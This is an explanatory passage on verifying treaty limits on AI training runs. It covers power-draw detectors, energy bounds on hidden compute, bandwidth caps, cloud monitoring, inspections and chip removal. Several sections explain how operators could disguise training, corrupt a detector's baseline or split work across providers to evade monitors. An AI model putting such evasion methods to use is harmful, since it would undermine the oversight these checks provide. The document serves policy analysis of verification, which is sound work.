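Researchers have made the most progress on the modern version of the statistical job profile. To train a model, a chip runs the model forward on some data, works backward to find how each weight should change, and then updates the weights. Inference needs only the forward pass. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. The update moves a lot of data but does little arithmetic, so the power draw briefly falls. Training therefore leaves a pattern in the chip's power draw.

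Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, read the built-in counters on Nvidia chips, which report power, temperature and similar quantities once a second. They taught a program to recognise training using 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200 instead of relying on the chip's own reports. They made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work, covering 17 language models and 25 non-AI tasks, and then recorded training disguised in four ways.

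In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) came closest to the 1996 idea. His detector learned what approved work looked like on one H200 and flagged everything else, so it needed no examples of hidden training. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for the rhythm of a large training run in the power use of a whole site. About once a second, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results. They tested the method on simulated power data because they had no measurements from a real site.

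| Study | Overall result | Hardest disguised training |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 98.2% of runs classified correctly | 43–87% detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 97% of recordings classified correctly | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an added rule |
| Kimpson | At least 99.9% of training samples flagged | At least 99.9% flagged |
| Kimpson and colleagues (simulated site) | At least 96% of undisguised runs detected within five minutes | At least 87% detected within a day |

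These results are much better than any obtained for the computers of the 1990s, but the conditions were favourable. Rahman and Tajdari assumed that the operator could not falsify the counters. Kimpson used one small model and did not test his detector against an operator who adapted the disguise to it. His method also depends on a recording of the approved work, and if the operator corrupts that recording, the detector can miss hidden training. Inspectors would therefore have to be present when the recording is made and test the detector regularly afterwards.

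The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28 to 69%. In small-scale tests of the most effective disguise against the site meter, an operator needed 93 to 267% more computing to train an equally good model. Even an imperfect detector could therefore delay a cheating government, and most supporters of the old export controls had hoped only for delay.

False alarms would matter more at a large site. Kimpson's detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of approved work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if that rate were typical, 10,000 chips with separate probes would raise about 1,100 an hour. A site meter would be more manageable. In the simulation, it gave a false alarm on 0.1% of the days observed, or about one a day across 1,000 sites. Other work with a similar rhythm could also set it off.

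### How much work a power meter could miss

Recognising a pattern is different from establishing how much computing took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, asked how much hidden work an operator could fit within a power reading that still looked honest. Without cooling and other overheads, their limit on energy comes down to this:

hidden work ≤ declared work × (highest honest cost − lowest honest cost) ÷ cost of hidden work

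The energy a chip uses per operation varies with the numbers it is handling and how it is running. Suppose an operator declares 100 units of work that could take between 0.8 and 1.2 joules each. If hidden work takes 0.5 joules a unit, inspectors reading the energy meter cannot rule out 100 × 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 80 units of it. If they re-run the declared work and narrow its energy use to between 0.98 and 1.02 joules a unit, they can rule out anything over 8 units.

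In measurements on Nvidia's A100 chips, hidden work could, in the worst case, equal 116% of what the machine could do in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 100% because the chip handles shorter numbers faster. The researchers calculated that one adversarial schedule could hide at least 41%. Under the strictest conditions, which included re-running the declared work, the limit on hidden work fell to 5.9%.

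This is compatible with the high detection rates, because the detectors rely on training having a recognisable pattern, while the energy limit allows for an operator who removes it. If the 5.9% limit also held for H100s, the 10,000-chip site could still complete a banned run in just over two months at DeepSeek's efficiency. Inspectors would need both methods because neither is reliable enough alone.

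### Slow links between groups of chips

Scher and Thiergart suggest isolating groups of AI chips from one another, much as the 1996 list isolated a computer from outside networks. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to each other but only a slow connection to everything else. The slow connection is enough for inference, which sends short pieces of text in and out, but not for the corrections that chips exchange in training.

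Suppose the group produces 100,000 word fragments a second at four bytes each, or 0.4 megabytes a second. A connection of one megabyte per second would be enough to serve its users, but the 200 gigabytes of corrections for a model with 100 billion weights would take 2.3 days to cross it. Several groups therefore could not practically train that model together by the ordinary method. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code.

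The group could still train a model by itself. Scher and colleagues calculate that 128 H100s would reach the banned 10²⁴ operations in about three months. Smaller groups would take longer but would have trouble running the largest models.

Training methods are also changing. Ansari cites research in which large-scale training needed about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between chips. If that cut the data in the example to two gigabytes, an exchange would take 33 minutes, which is less than the 38 minutes between exchanges in one decentralised training project. Ansari found no published analysis of what speed limit would prevent advanced training while allowing legitimate work.

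### Cloud providers in the exporter's old role

A cloud provider is better placed to check on users than IBM's engineer at China's weather agency was, because it owns the chips and rents them out. Its billing records show who is paying, how many chips they use and for how long, and its access controls let it cut them off. Ansari considers both tools usable now.

Rahman and Tajdari's method fits this arrangement well because a customer who rents a machine controls only the software it runs, so the provider can usually trust the chip's counters. Earlier researchers had identified AI training with 95% accuracy from the power use, network traffic and chip activity that a provider can observe, but only when users cooperated.

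No public system combines the records of different providers, so a customer could avoid detection by dividing its work among several. In 2023 President Biden ordered American cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained large models, but the government revoked the order in January 2025. Providers also have the same conflict of interest as the supercomputer exporters of the 1990s, since they would be reporting on their own paying customers. And a provider cannot act as a check on a government that controls it.

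### The argument for monitored use

Supporters of monitoring think hardware can check how a computer is used without searching its owner's data, which the safeguard plans had no way to do. A meter on a power cable does not read that data, and the operator's software cannot change its readings.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, expect that governments could eventually combine six largely independent sources of evidence: security features in the chips, devices that intercept network traffic, external sensors, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. If they really were independent, three checks that each missed half of all violations would together miss only one in eight.

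The researchers acknowledged that the technical methods could probably be bypassed until engineers did much more work on them. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need less preparation, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

Such checks still require some trust in the operator. Someone has to guard the meter and witness the recordings of approved work, and the energy limit is tight only if the operator lets inspectors re-run its jobs. The checks are also more intrusive than they first appear. An alarm from Kimpson's detector means only that the work differed from the declaration, so inspectors would then have to find out what it was. Hardware could still make searches of programs and data much rarer, because it would give inspectors a reason to choose particular jobs.

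### The argument for removing the chips

Some critics doubt that anyone can restrict a general-purpose machine to particular uses. Ansari cites Mueller's objection that AI computing is "just distributed computing", and that governing it would therefore require controlling distributed computing in general. Ansari's later survey, *Beyond Training* (2026), rated 20 ways of monitoring or controlling models in use. Fifteen relied on technology already in commercial production, but it judged none adequate against a government that ran the models itself and was determined to cheat.

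If governments refuse inspections, as China did in the 1990s, it would be simpler to remove the chips. An inspector can confirm that a hall is empty, or that its racks have no power, without knowing what the chips would have computed.

Scher and colleagues considered destroying existing chips and ending production. They saw a clear benefit in this, because a country that decided to cheat would first have to build chip factories, which would be slow and conspicuous. They preferred monitoring because they thought it feasible and wanted people to keep the benefits of existing AI. But under their draft, if inspectors cannot establish that a site is complying, its operator must switch off the chips and let them confirm that it has done so. This would put the burden of proof on the operator, whereas a buyer in the 1990s kept its computer running whether or not anyone could check it.

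Removing chips makes verification easier only for chips that inspectors know about. A government could hide some under either policy, but it would have more reason to under removal, where it would lose the chips it declared, than under a monitoring treaty, where declaring them would preserve its right to use them. Scher and Thiergart recommend developing chips that can only perform inference, which may eventually provide an option between the two. Replacing ordinary chips with these would remove the ability to train models while keeping existing services running.

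### Would governments consent to inspection?

China had little to gain from letting American officials see computers it had already bought. Under a treaty, it would be able to inspect American data centres in return. Rival powers have accepted such exchanges before. Scher and colleagues point out that the START I nuclear treaty led to hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years, and that a 1987 missile treaty allowed 13 years of inspections at former production sites. At some of those sites, however, inspectors watched the gates and could not go inside. Checking how a data centre uses its chips would require more access.

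The draft treaty allows for less physical access at military and intelligence sites, which makes it easier to accept but weakens the checks where a government would be most likely to cheat. Governments may also reject chips that a foreign power could disable remotely. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not exist.

A government could also withdraw its consent and expel the inspectors. It could then begin training the same day on chips it had kept, but would need years to rebuild an industry it had dismantled. This is the best argument for removal, because better monitoring equipment would not prevent it.

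### Large sites and small ones

A few very large data centres would be easier to watch than the scattered computers that Commerce's agents visited in the 1990s. Staff could be stationed at each one permanently, as the United States already stations two resident safety inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. They could guard the meters, witness recordings and check the cables, which would remove one of the main weaknesses of the old visits.

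But a ban at 10²⁴ operations would also have to cover much smaller sites. Scher and colleagues think that sites with 100,000 H100s are hard to hide and that intelligence agencies could probably find those with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be difficult to find. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s could complete a banned run in 12 days by their arithmetic, or in about 39 at DeepSeek's efficiency. Hidden sites would be as serious a problem for removal as for monitoring.

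### When running a model helps to build the next one

A treaty that permits inference but bans large training runs assumes that inspectors can tell the two apart by purpose as well as by power draw. Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that running a model can be a large part of making a better one. A developer can have a model write many proofs or programs, keep the correct ones, and train a new model on them.

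His main example is AlphaGo Zero, which Google DeepMind built to play the board game Go. The model suggested promising moves, and a search program called it thousands of times to look further ahead. Together they played much better than the model alone. DeepMind had this combined system play 25,000 games against itself, trained the model to imitate its choices, and repeated the cycle. Language models may not improve as quickly this way, because it is harder to judge whether an essay is good than whether a game was won.

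If a data centre did only the first half of such a cycle, its power meter would correctly show inference. Inspectors could still look for the training that followed, but the treaty would have to specify whether the earlier inference counted towards the 10²⁴ limit. If it did, inspectors would need to know what users planned to do with a model's answers. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) adds that inference and training are even harder to distinguish in a system that keeps learning while it works.

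An approved model can also help researchers find more efficient training methods, so that each operation below the limit achieves more. Scher and colleagues would restrict such research as well. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers enforcing this kind of restriction by screening all of a model's inputs and outputs. Users might disguise their requests, and because inference needs relatively few chips, inspectors would have to monitor almost every relevant cluster. They would also be reading people's conversations with AI systems, so monitoring would lose the advantage of leaving private data alone.

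The safeguard plans had the same difficulty with certified programs that could do civilian or military work depending on the data. Scher and colleagues accept that checking for the creation of new models is much easier than checking what existing ones are doing, and that checking existing models could become impossible as they improve. Monitoring is therefore a plausible way to enforce a limit on large training runs at known sites, if governments let inspectors stay there, but a poor way to enforce a ban on AI research. Switching the chips off would avoid having to judge what each answer was for, but would also end the harmless uses.
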